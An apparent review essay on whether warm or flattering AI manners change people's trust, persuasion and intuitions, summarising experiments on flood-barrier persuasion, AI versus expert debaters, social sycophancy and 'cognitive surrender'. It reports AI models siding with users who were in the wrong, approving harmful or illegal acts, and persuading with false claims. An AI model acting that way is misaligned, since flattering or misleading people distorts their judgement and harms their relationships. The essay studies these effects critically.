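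Two other studies link humanlike AI with stated trust, but neither shows that a warm manner caused the trust. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) had 1,256 people use an AI system for financial decisions. People who found the system more humanlike trusted it more, both as capable and as caring, and those who trusted it more saw less risk in following its advice. Finding the system humanlike went with seeing less risk among people who knew little about finance, but more risk among those who knew a lot.

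If this is cause and effect, a humanlike manner makes the people least able to spot bad advice less cautious. However, although Reani and colleagues varied the system's design, they used each person's rating of how human it seemed as the predictor. They argue that two people can see the same screen and experience it differently, and that trust depends on the experience. That is reasonable, but relying on these ratings gives up the main advantage of an experiment, because someone who already likes AI may rate a system as both more human and more trustworthy, whatever its design.

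Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Flexible*, gave 60 people a chatbot with eight sliders for its personality, including how decent, vibrant or subservient it was. People used it to discuss a stressful deadline, a nightmare and a problem leading a team, and reported greater trust in it. Everyone could move the sliders, so the trust may have come from having control, which users don't have when a chatbot is warm by default, rather than from any particular personality.

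Sycophancy has a clearer effect on stated trust than warmth does. Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that people trusted sycophantic models more, though these models differ from others in what they tell people as well as in tone.

### The flood-barrier experiment

To test whether warmth changes behaviour, a researcher has to keep the advice the same and vary only how warmly the AI gives it. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) came close to this in *Personalized to Persuade*. They told 407 people in the UK about an invented, flood-prone city that was considering an automatic barrier system. In the scenario, experts had identified risks in the project and recommended setting money aside for them, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100.

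Participants then questioned an AI assistant based on GPT-5.4. The researchers had instructed it to argue that the experts had exaggerated the risks, using the same prepared arguments with everyone, but not to recommend a decision or openly disagree with the experts. After the conversation, participants made the decision and rated their confidence again. The researchers counted a fall in confidence as persuasion, and a switch from approving the budget to rejecting it as reliance on the AI.

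Each participant got one of four versions of the assistant. Its tone was either neutral or warm, and its explanations were either general or tailored to the person's work, studies or hobbies. In tailored replies, the assistant said it would explain the matter in terms of the person's background, then used analogies from that field. The warmth consisted only of a greeting that praised the question, such as "Great question", and some emojis. Participants still rated the warm versions as warmer, at 5.4 out of 7 compared with 4.5 for the neutral ones.

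| Version of the assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts (points out of 100) | Share of initial approvers who switched to rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, general | 11.5 | 60% |
| Neutral, tailored | 4.4 | 54% |
| Warm, general | 4.0 | 58% |
| Warm, tailored | 8.2 | 56% |

The assistant that was neither warm nor tailored was the most persuasive. After allowing for differences between participants, adding warmth alone made the fall in confidence nearly 8 points smaller, and tailoring alone had about the same effect. Combining the two restored most of the lost persuasiveness, and the remaining gap from the plain version could have been chance. Averaged over the general and tailored versions, warmth made a difference of less than 2 points, which could also have been chance, so the experiment doesn't show that warmth generally makes an AI less persuasive. It does count against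 the idea that friendliness reliably makes the same arguments more convincing.

Yazan and colleagues offer several explanations, none of which they tested. Emojis may make the assistant look incompetent in a discussion of flood risk, and praise may make people suspect that someone is trying to win them over. Analogies may dilute the arguments, since the tailored replies were 21 words longer but contained nothing more about the budget. References to a person's hobbies may seem natural from a friendly assistant and odd from a formal one, which would explain why friendliness and tailoring worked better together than either did alone.

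The decisions hardly varied with the assistant's manner. Among people who had first approved the budget, 80 of the 140 who got a neutral assistant (57 percent) switched to rejecting it, as did 86 of the 151 who got a warm one (also 57 percent). The experiment does not rule out an effect of warmth on decisions, because groups of this size are too small to reliably detect a difference of several percentage points. But any effect was small compared with the share of people who changed their minds with either assistant.

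That number also calls for some caution. Yazan and colleagues describe these people as deferring to an AI over experts, but participants had read only the experts' case and then heard only the case against it. Many might have changed their minds after getting the same arguments from a person or a sheet of paper, and the experiment didn't test this. There was also no right answer, so nobody can tell whether the new decisions were worse.

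Stated trust did not vary reliably with the assistant's manner either. To measure "emotional trust", which is close to comfort, the survey asked participants how secure, comfortable and content they felt about relying on the assistant. The questions on "competent trust" were mostly about integrity, asking whether the assistant was honest and unbiased. People who thought it honest were more likely to reject the budget after the conversation, but feeling comfortable did not clearly predict the decision. Among people who thought the assistant equally honest, those who felt more comfortable lost less confidence in the experts.

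People gave these answers after making their decision, so some may have called the assistant honest because it had already convinced them. But the answers don't support the idea that comfort makes people comply. People who said they knew more about AI trusted the assistant less but followed it more, a further sign that a low trust score doesn't mean somebody will ignore the advice.

### Why AI persuades so well

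If a warm manner did not persuade the people in the flood-barrier experiment, something else must have. The best evidence on what that might be comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI models with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 typed conversations. In most of these, people rated their agreement with a position on British policy before and after talking to a human or an AI that argued for it.

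The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win cash prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people's opinions 8.3 points out of 100 more than a chat about something unrelated did, and the AI models moved them another 4.6 points. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. One analysis put the AI's lead at 6.0 points before this coaching and 4.1 points after it.

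The AI no longer did better than the coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues held it to messages of human length at human speed. Normally it wrote about 294 words per message in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Under these limits, it also made only about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from 37. Across the human and AI groups in the first two studies, those that made more claims were more persuasive, and the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the differences in persuasiveness between groups.

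People rated the slower version of the AI 7.5 points more human, yet it persuaded them less. They rated it about 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned from it, and about 7 points lower on how well it understood them. If seeming human were the main source of the AI's influence, the slower version should have been more persuasive.

The human persuaders' results support the same conclusion. For 71 percent of their conversations, they reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or attentive listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones.

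The AI also raised more money than professional fundraisers. Participants chatted with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. The researchers had told the AI to explain what a donation achieves, but people also rated it as more empathetic and enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers, so its manner may have contributed.

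Warmth may still play a role, because Hackenburg and colleagues never varied it on its own. They instructed the AI to persuade with information, so it isn't surprising that information explains its success. An AI that tried to win people over through rapport might also succeed. The flood-barrier experiment fills part of this gap. It varied the tone while keeping the arguments the same, and warmth brought no gain.

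Tailoring has a similarly mixed record. Yazan and colleagues report that an earlier political experiment by Hackenburg's group, with some 77,000 participants, found that tailoring did little to persuade people. They also cite studies that found it helped, but some of those did not compare the tailored AI with an equally well-informed one that did not tailor its replies.

An AI that persuades through the quantity of information it gives isn't necessarily safer than one that persuades through charm. Hackenburg and colleagues found that false claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and that people could barely tell when a conversation partner was getting things wrong. The AI's influence on opinions shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the researchers found no remaining effect on donations after about four and a half months. But an effect that fades over months can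 still matter when someone has to decide right away, such as a person who asks an AI at midnight whether to call a doctor.

### Agreeing with a warm AI when it is wrong

Warmth may matter more when people ask an AI a factual question than it did for the voters and donors in these experiments, because people asking such questions often have no opinion of their own and no opposing case to compare with the answer.

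Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, who ran the flood-barrier experiment, had earlier tested this with 199 people in *The Decision to Verify* (2026). They gave each person six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. A chatbot suggested an answer to each, and three of its answers were wrong. About half the participants saw neutral answers. The others saw the same answers in a warm style that opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic together. A button led straight to a web search, and a browser extension recorded which pages people visited.

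When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with it more often if it was warm. Yazan and colleagues think this happened because people were unsure of the answer. That could also explain why warmth had no similar effect in the flood-barrier experiment, where participants already had the experts' assessment and could weigh the arguments themselves. People taking the quiz had little to weigh, so they had to decide whether to take the chatbot's word for it, and a friendly tone may make people more willing to do that.

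Being able to check answers elsewhere did not solve the problem. Whether people checked depended more on their existing attitudes, such as how much they already trusted chatbots, than on the answer they were given. Some always checked and others never did. People who consulted another AI tool were more often right, but those who used ordinary web pages were not. The researchers had picked questions with misleading search results, which may partly explain why people who used web pages did no better.

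Both experiments probably understate the difference between a warm AI and a cold one. In each, people rated even the neutral assistant above the middle of the scale for warmth, so the researchers were comparing a friendly AI with a friendlier one. Emojis and praise are also a poor substitute for the warmth in the reply about the tight chest, which recognised that the man was frightened. A careful expression of concern might have a stronger or different effect.

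Some invented numbers show why even a modest effect on agreement would matter. The harm from wrong answers depends on how often an AI is wrong and how often people accept its wrong answers:

share of answers that are wrong and followed = error rate × acceptance rate for wrong answers

Suppose a plain assistant gets 20 percent of difficult questions wrong and people accept 60 percent of its wrong answers. People then accept a wrong answer to 12 percent of the questions. If a warmer version gets 27 percent wrong and people accept 70 percent of those answers, the share rises to about 19 percent. Most of the increase comes from the extra errors, which would raise the share to about 16 percent even if people still accepted only 60 percent of wrong answers. People's greater readiness to agree adds almost 3 points. To bring the share back down to 12 percent, people would have to be more sceptical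 of the warm assistant than of the plain one, accepting no more than 44 percent of its wrong answers.

Warmth might also make people accept more of the correct answers. If the acceptance rates were the same for right and wrong answers, then out of every 100 answers, people would follow 48 correct ones from the plain assistant and 51 from the warm one, but they would also follow 7 more wrong ones from the warm one. If an assistant were wrong only 1 percent of the time, with or without warmth, the same rise in acceptance from 60 to 70 percent would be a clear benefit. Out of every 1,000 answers, people would follow about 99 more correct ones and only one more wrong one.

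## Can feeling at ease with an AI help people use their intuitions?

People who accept what an AI tells them sometimes have an intuition that contradicts it. The man with the tight chest may have sensed, before he typed anything, that this was not his usual stress. A comforting assistant could make it easier for him to take that feeling seriously or to ignore it. Which would be better for him depends on how reliable the feeling is.

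### When an intuition deserves belief

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to answer this together. Kahneman had mostly studied how intuition goes wrong, while Klein had studied firefighters and other experts whose quick judgements are often right. They expected to disagree, but as they explain in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), they agreed on most of what mattered. Both accept Herbert Simon's view that skilled intuition is a kind of recognition. A cue in the situation brings back information from memory, and that information provides the answer, which may be all the person is aware of.

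If intuition works this way, it can be skilled only if two conditions hold. The environment has to be regular enough to contain cues that correlate with what the person is judging. The person also needs to have learned those cues, which takes practice and good feedback about earlier judgements.

Nurses in newborn intensive care can meet both conditions, because life-threatening infections in newborns have early signs and an experienced nurse has seen many sick babies. Some nurses could tell that a baby was developing such an infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first they could not say how they knew. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified a range of cues, including some that had not yet appeared in the medical literature and a few that were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

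A stock-picker's hunch doesn't meet the first condition. If public information reliably showed that a share was about to rise, buyers would already have pushed up the price, so a trader can't learn to recognise such signs even with decades of practice. Many people also have good intuitions in one part of their work and poor ones in another. Auditors, for example, may judge unpaid invoices well and signs of fraud badly.

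Good and bad intuitions can feel the same. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Figures from the training school showed his assessments were almost worthless, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He and Klein therefore advise people to judge an intuition by the environment and the person's experience, and to give little weight to the person's confidence. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a similar consensus among researchers that expert judgement develops only under particular conditions.

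An AI would help people use their gut feelings if it made those feelings more accurate, or made it easier to tell which ones to believe. Making people more confident in their gut feelings does not necessarily help.

### Does a good mood sharpen intuition?

The best evidence that comfort could make intuitions more accurate comes from a word puzzle. People see three words and have a couple of seconds to decide whether a fourth word links them. "Deep", "salt" and "foam" all go with "sea", while "dream", "ball" and "book" have no common link. People can often sense a link without finding the linking word, so researchers can use the puzzle to score a small intuition as right or wrong.

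Bolte, Goschke and Kuhl (2003), in *Emotion and Intuition*, found that people in a neutral mood did better than chance on these puzzles, even when they had not consciously worked out the answer. In a second experiment, the researchers first put people in a good mood, and their judgements improved. One explanation is that a good mood broadens attention and helps distant associations come to mind.

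A pleasant feeling can also make people see more links without making them more accurate. The figures in *Intuitive Judgments in Depression and the Role of Processing Fluency* (Remmers, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) help to explain the difference. Leaving out puzzles they had solved, healthy participants said that 47 percent of the linked triads were linked, and wrongly said the same of 28 percent of the unlinked ones. Their intuitive accuracy is the gap between these figures:

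accuracy = share of linked triads called linked − share of unlinked triads called linked = 47 − 28 = 19 points

If a good mood raised only the first figure, to 57 percent, accuracy would rise to 29 points. If it raised both figures by 10 points, people would sense a connection more often, but accuracy would still be 19 points. According to Remmers and colleagues, subtle positive cues, such as a happy face flashed too briefly to notice, make people more inclined to see a link whether or not one exists. Bolte and colleagues reported an improvement in accuracy, which this inclination alone would not explain.

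Research on low mood and intuition is mixed. Remmers and colleagues expected the 35 patients with depression in their study to do worse than the 35 healthy participants, as patients had in earlier research. The patients scored 18 points for accuracy, practically the same as the healthy participants. Depression isn't the same as a passing bad mood, so this result doesn't refute the 2003 experiment, but it is evidence against the general idea that low mood weakens intuition. Baumann and Kuhl (2002), in *Intuition, Affect, and Personality*, found that a lingering bad mood went with worse judgements among people who have trouble calming themselves down. If comfort does improve intuition, it may help these people most.

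These are mostly small laboratory studies. Naranowicz (2022), in *Mood effects on semantic processes*, reviewed research on mood and language and called for more replications and measures against publication bias, in which positive results are published more often than negative ones.

The puzzle also suits intuition unusually well. Anyone fluent in a language has spent years learning which words go together, and these associations are widely shared, so both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions hold. A good mood might help a nurse in the same way, but it can't help the stock-picker, who has no real pattern to recognise.

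### Good moods and lies

Seeing connections more readily is a disadvantage when there are none to recognise. Forgas's *On The Role of Affect in Interpersonal Trust* describes an experiment in which people judged sentences that a website had put together at random from New Age vocabulary, such as "Good health imparts reality to subtle creativity". People in a good mood found more meaning in these sentences than people in a neutral or bad mood. They also read them faster and remembered less of them.

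Forgas and East (2008), in *On being happy and gullible*, tested whether mood affects how well people detect lies. Participants watched a film that changed their mood, then saw videos of people who denied stealing something. Half of these people were lying, and the researchers had offered everyone in the videos free cinema tickets if viewers believed them.

According to the paper's abstract, a bad mood made people more sceptical and better at detecting lies, and a good mood did the opposite. Forgas later reported that the sad viewers did better than chance, but the happy and neutral viewers did not. This suggests that the benefit of sadness was clearer than any harm from happiness. Someone who turns to an AI while troubled may be more alert than usual, and soothing them could take away that alertness without making them more gullible than they normally are.

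Sad people may detect lies better than happy people because they pay attention to different cues. Reinhard and Schwarz (2012), in *The influence of affective states on the process of lie detection*, cite evidence that words are a better guide to lying than gestures and expressions. They predict that sad people will concentrate on the words and happy people on the visible behaviour.

A Korean study, Park (2015), suggests that certainty is the important factor. Anger made people surer of their judgements and worse at detecting lies, while sadness made them less sure and better at it. Both feelings are unpleasant, so unpleasantness alone can't explain the difference. If certainty explains it, an assistant could comfort people without making them less careful, as long as it didn't also remove their doubts. Telling someone that their fear is understandable would then be safer than telling them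 there is nothing to fear.

Much of this evidence comes from Forgas and his colleagues, and other researchers only partly confirmed a related finding. Forgas reported in 1998 that happy people are more likely to attribute someone's behaviour to that person's character when the situation is the real cause. Stalder and Cook found this only among participants who were already having a good day. They also warn that the original procedure may have hinted at the expected answer, and that happy people may be especially likely to go along with such hints.

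The researchers mostly changed people's moods with films or other tasks unrelated to the later judgement. Feeling at ease with a listener could work differently, particularly if the listener is asking about what troubles the person.

### When ease feels like truth

A comforting reply from a language model is usually pleasant and easy to read. Schwarz and colleagues (2020) review evidence that people use how easily they can take something in (its "processing fluency") to judge whether it is true, risky or trustworthy.

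*Processing of veracity cues* describes an experiment by Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz that varied only the colour of the text. People read statements in black or yellow letters on a white background. They judged the yellow statements, which were hard to read, to be true about as often as chance would predict. They judged the black statements to be true more often than chance, whether or not they were true.

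This finding has not replicated well. *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments* reports two online studies in which people read high-contrast statements faster but were no more likely to believe them. The original effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations.

Repeating a claim has a larger effect on belief, about half a standard deviation, and the evidence for it is much stronger. Stump, Rummel and Voss (2021) note in *Is it all about the feeling?* that researchers have replicated the effect more than 50 times. An assistant that keeps telling someone their worry is just nerves may therefore become more believable without giving any new reason. Clear, well-formatted text is probably a smaller concern.

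Ease can be a reasonable cue to truth. *Truth feels easy* reports five experiments with 712 participants, which tested whether statements that people know to be true seem easier to read than ones they know to be false. The early experiments found that they do. People may therefore have learned from experience that ease and truth go together. Like any other intuition, this one works only while the pattern behind it holds. A language model can write a false sentence as smoothly as a true one, so the ease of reading its answers is weak evidence that they are right.

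### Telling an AI more

Comfort might also help by getting people to talk. Someone who doesn't expect to be judged may admit a fear or petty resentment that they would hide from a friend, and saying it may help them understand it.

Forgas also describes experiments on conversations between people, in which participants in a good mood told their partners more intimate and more varied things about themselves. But what they said was also more positive and more abstract. This is a drawback for someone trying to work out why they feel uneasy, because they probably need specific and unpleasant details.

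People may be less open with an AI than with a person. In the closeness experiments by Kleinert and colleagues, students wrote shorter answers when they thought their partner was an AI. An AI may free people from the fear of being judged but also give them less reason to put effort into explaining themselves.

### Questions as a way to reach an intuition

The interviews with the nurses offer a model for an AI that tries to draw out a person's own view. The interviewers could not rely on the nurses to explain their decisions, because people are often wrong about why they decided something, so they asked about specific incidents and worked out the cues from the answers. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, which researchers used to create a training programme for new nurses. An assistant could likewise ask when a feeling began, what was happening at the time and what the person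 had expected. However, the nurses had real expertise and skilled human interviewers, so the success of the interviews doesn't show how well an AI would do with an ordinary worry.

Questions can also put ideas into people's heads. Kahneman and Klein give the example of asking one group whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, asking another group the same question with $30,000, and then having both groups estimate the average. Their estimates can be expected to differ by about $35,000. The higher number brings Mercedes and BMWs to mind, and people confidently deny that it influenced them.

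A good mood may make people more susceptible to leading questions. In one experiment in *Mood effects on eyewitness memory* (Forgas, Laham and Vargas, 2005), students saw a woman interrupt a lecture. A week later, the researchers changed the students' moods and asked misleading questions, such as one about a brown coat the woman had not worn. Across three experiments, people in a good mood added more false details to their memories and people in a bad mood added fewer. They were unaware that their mood had any effect. A friendly assistant therefore risks suggesting a false answer if it asks "is it your new boss who worries you?" rather than "when did you start to feel this way?"

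### A job offer that feels wrong

Suppose a woman has been offered a better-paid job but has felt uneasy since the final interview. She has worked in offices for fifteen years, under many managers. She tells an AI assistant that the job looks perfect and that she can't explain why she is hesitating.

A reassuring assistant might tell a woman who feels uneasy about a job offer that nerves are normal before a big change and that she has earned this chance. She feels better and accepts the offer. Another might say, just as kindly, that the feeling is worth taking seriously, and ask when it started. She remembers that whenever she asked a future colleague a question, the manager answered for them. She has worked for two managers who did this, and both jobs went badly.

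An example with invented numbers can show what happens to the information in her feeling in each conversation. In this example, 20 of 100 offers like hers turn out to be bad jobs.

| How the person feels about the offer | Bad jobs | Good jobs | Chance that the job is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not uneasy | 8 | 56 | 12.5% |
| Uneasy, reason unknown | 12 | 24 | 33% |
| Uneasy, and traces it to something specific | 8 | 4 | 67% |
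| Uneasy, and finds only general nerves | 4 | 20 | 17% |

The last two rows divide the 36 uneasy people by what they find when they look for a reason. Before the conversation, the woman's chance of getting a bad job is 33 percent. Reassurance makes her feel like the people in the top row, but her risk is still 33 percent because the assistant has told her nothing about the job. The question helps her remember how the manager behaved, and with that information her risk is 67 percent. If she had found only general nerves, her risk would have been 17 percent, and it would have been reasonable to reassure her.

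All this assumes that her unease is more common with bad jobs than with good ones. If it were equally common with both, the first two rows would each show 20 percent, and her unease alone would contain no information, so reassuring her would lose none. The question might still lead her to remember something useful, but it could also do harm by helping her find a convincing explanation for a meaningless feeling. Kahneman and Klein point out that people's confidence often depends on how well their information fits together, even when the information is poor.

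Her feeling may also have several parts, some more trustworthy than others. She has had years to learn how managers treat their staff, but her hunch about whether the company will still be doing well in ten years is more like the stock-picker's. Even her impression of the manager comes from a single interview, and Kahneman's experience with the officer candidates shows how misleading such impressions can be. So the memory isn't enough by itself to justify turning down the job, but it is a good reason to find out more, perhaps by talking to a member of the team alone or asking why the last person left.

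A pleasant conversation can also create a feeling of its own. Naranowicz describes a theory that people often mistake their current mood for a reaction to whatever they are judging. If so, the woman might mistake her enjoyment of a friendly chat for a sense that the job is right. Knowing where a feeling comes from may weaken this effect. When Stump and colleagues told some participants, falsely, that hidden images might be affecting their feelings, repetition did less to make statements seem true. The assistant could honestly do something similar by asking the woman what she has learned about the job that makes her calmer.

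The two assistants in this example are equally kind but differ in what they do with the feeling. To find out whether kindness itself helps, researchers would have to ask people the same questions in a warm style and in a plain one. They would also have to check whether people's decisions fitted the facts better, because both assistants might leave their users equally satisfied.

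## Can an AI change what feels right to a person without their noticing?

An AI could change someone's intuition without their noticing by affirming a hunch they already have, answering before they have formed a view, or giving the same kind of answer so often that it becomes their own first thought. The person can be satisfied with the conversation and may believe they felt that way all along.

Researchers have tested whether AI can affirm, replace or retrain people's judgements, mostly using quarrels, puzzles and pictures rather than symptoms. Few measured intuition in the strict sense, so some of the evidence is indirect.

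### Taking the user's side

Cheng and colleagues studied what happens when an AI approves of what a person has done, which they call social sycophancy. An AI can do this without agreeing with anything the person says. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the AI answers "You did what's right for you", the AI contradicts them but still takes their side. Such a reply strengthens the person's good opinion of themselves, but it also works against the uneasy intuition that made them write.

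The researchers first gave 11 models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, more than 11,000 requests for advice and descriptions of things people had done or were considering. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. One set contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case, but the models took the poster's side 51 percent of the time.

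The Decoder describes one of these posts, from somebody who had hung their rubbish on a tree because a park had no bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable".

Another set described 6,560 harmful, dishonest or illegal acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. Among replies that clearly took a side, the models approved of the act 47 percent of the time. A typical model took a clear side in about 1,400 replies, less than a quarter of the total.

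Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. They read a single reply that either approved of that person's behaviour or sided with the Reddit users. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives in a live chat with an AI, which replied eight times and was either approving or disapproving. Everyone then rated how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship by apologising, improving the situation or changing their own behaviour.

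| Experiment | Participants | Feeling "in the right" after approval (7-point scale) | Willingness to repair after approval (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral style | 804 | 2.04 points higher (62%) | 1.45 points lower (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 1.53 points higher (43%) | 1.03 points lower (21%) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | 1.04 points higher (25%) | 0.49 points lower (10%) |

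The effects were smaller for real conflicts, perhaps because people already had firm views about them. A shift of one point on a seven-point scale is still large for a single short chat. Approval from the AI also made people less likely to apologise or admit fault when the researchers asked them to write a message to the other person in the dispute. After an approving reply, 50 percent did so, compared with 75 percent after a disapproving one.

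One reason may be that the approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. An AI can make someone feel more justified by leaving out a consideration that would have troubled them, and people rarely notice an omission.

All these figures compare approval with disapproval. The experiments included no neutral reply, because people often read replies intended to be neutral as mildly approving. Some of the difference may therefore come from the disapproving AI making people feel guiltier than they would have felt on their own. The live chats also had no outside verdict on who was at fault, so some participants who felt they were in the right may have been correct. The experiments show that an AI's approval or disapproval can greatly change how strongly people feel they are in the right, but not how often it makes that feeling less accurate.

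They also measured the feeling right after one reply or one chat. Cheng told Stanford News (2026) that she worries people will lose the skills to deal with difficult social situations. That concern is reasonable, but testing it would take a much longer study.

### Agreement or a friendly tone?

The first experiment also varied the AI's style. Some participants read a reply in a warm, informal and personal style, while others read one with the same verdict in a neutral, machine-like style. Style had no significant effect on how right participants felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. It also did not significantly change the effect of the AI's approval on either measure.

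The experiment could have missed a small effect of style. The estimate for approval had a margin of error of about a third of a point, so a difference of that size between warm and neutral replies might not have shown up clearly. Such a difference would still have been far smaller than the two-point gap between approval and disapproval.

Approval increased people's trust in the AI's integrity, but slightly less when the reply was warm. This difference was only just statistically significant, so the finding needs repeating. It resembles the result of the flood-barrier experiment, in which praise and emojis also did not make an AI more persuasive.

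A warm style might matter more in other situations. Participants in this experiment read one reply about somebody else's dispute, and the researchers didn't vary the tone in the live chats about real conflicts. Nobody has ruled out that warmth would affect a person who had confided in the same assistant for months.

The second experiment tested whether it matters who gives the approval. Participants read identical replies, but the researchers told some that a person had written them and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed AI less and thought its replies were worse. Even so, its approval influenced their judgement of themselves about as much as a person's did.

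People who considered the adviser objective were more strongly affected. Across the experiments, participants often described the approving AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest", although it was only taking their side. This is the clearest sign that they hadn't noticed what was happening. They believed they had consulted an outsider who happened to agree with them. A gushing tone might reveal the bias, but people can easily mistake calm, neutral approval for an impartial verdict.

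### Warning people about it

If flattery influences people because they don't notice it, pointing it out should weaken its influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,610 people. Each participant talked to an AI about a real conflict, and the researchers had instructed the AI to treat the participant's actions as reasonable and justified. One group saw no warning. A second saw a banner above the chat that said only that the chatbot was an AI. The third group's banner added that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the fourth group's also said that this could harm relationships and well-being.

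The plain AI label had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The two stronger warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, depending on the kind of trust, but had no significant effect on how right people felt they were or on their willingness to repair the relationship. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues conclude that warnings change what people think of an AI without reducing its influence, and may therefore give a false sense of protection.

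The results support a weaker conclusion, that the warnings may have reduced the AI's influence a little, but not nearly enough to cancel the effect of approval in the earlier experiments. The most detailed warning made the AI seem less objective by 0.11 standard deviations and made people feel less in the right by 0.09. Only the first result was statistically significant, but the two are almost the same size.

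None of the warnings reduced people's sense that the AI understood, accepted and cared for them. The researchers suggest that approval may influence people through this feeling, which a warning addressed to their reasoning does not change. This is compatible with the finding that a friendly style makes no difference, because approval can make people feel understood without any friendly wording. If so, an AI's agreement can make it seem well-meaning even without emojis and endearments.

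### Are people any less sycophantic?

Shaoshuai Meng, a life scientist at Peking University, challenged the comparison with human advice in a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. The journal published it in July 2026 with a reply from Cheng and her colleagues. Meng accepts that the experiments show cause and effect but doubts that highly rated online comments are a fair sample of human behaviour. Meng writes, "Humans are also likely to behave sycophantically" (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*).

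The objection has some force, because someone who tells a close friend about an argument will often hear that they were right, and strangers on Reddit have no friendship to protect. Cheng and her colleagues respond that the right comparison depends on what people expect an AI to be. They chose judgements from people with no stake in the dispute because users often treat AI as a neutral source of information. They got similar results with paid online workers instead of Reddit users, and they agree that nobody has yet made the comparison with friends and relatives.

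This dispute concerns whether AI flatters people more than other people do. It doesn't affect the experiments, which assigned people at random to receive approval or not. Even if friends are just as sycophantic, people know their friends are on their side and can take that into account.

Meng also warns that making AI less sycophantic could make it seem less empathetic and less pleasant to use. If a friendly tone doesn't cause the harm, as the result about style suggests, developers could keep it and remove only the unearned approval. But people rated approving replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality, so an honest assistant might lose some of its appeal even if it kept the friendly tone.

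### Letting an AI answer first

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), a preprint from the Wharton School, examines what happens when people let an AI supply a view, rather than affirm one they already had. Psychologists often divide thinking into fast intuition, called System 1, and slow deliberation, called System 2. Shaw and Nave add System 3, the reasoning an AI does outside the person's head.

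They use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny and treating it as your own. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which someone gives a tool part of a task but still directs the reasoning, as when an accountant uses a calculator. Nave told Wharton Executive Education (2026) that a person who surrenders adopts the AI's decision "without recognizing the transfer has occurred".

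To test the idea, Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could use ChatGPT on the same screen as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation.

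People working alone solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. Those who could use ChatGPT solved 71.0 percent when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5 percent when it was set to give wrong ones. That is a gain of 25 points and a loss of just over 14, though the paper's abstract gives the loss as 15. People consulted ChatGPT on slightly more than half the puzzles, and they followed 93 percent of its correct answers and 80 percent of its wrong ones.

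People with ChatGPT were also more confident in their answers, at 77 out of 100 compared with 65 for those working alone. Getting more wrong answers from it did not make them significantly less confident.

In another experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some people for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they were right. This group rejected 42 percent of ChatGPT's wrong answers, compared with 20 percent in the group without pay or feedback. So pay and feedback can make people more careful. Even then, those who regularly used ChatGPT solved only 41 percent of the puzzles it got wrong. When everyone had to work without it, people with the same pay and feedback answered correctly 64 percent of the time.

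### Was it surrender?

Following an AI without checking can be a sensible policy. Shaw and Nave say so themselves, and Shaw told Knowledge at Wharton that there are many cases where switching off thought is a good thing, though not in high-stakes areas such as health care. Their results allow a rough calculation of when it pays. If q is the share of puzzles on which ChatGPT is right, and people use it in the same way whatever its record, then

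percentage of puzzles solved with ChatGPT = 31.5 + 39.5 × q

When ChatGPT is right half the time, people solve about 51 percent of the puzzles, compared with 46 percent alone. They would still solve 46 percent if it were right only 36 percent of the time, and 67 percent if it were right 90 percent of the time. So people in the experiment did slightly better on average with a chatbot that the researchers had sabotaged, and they had no reason to expect sabotage.

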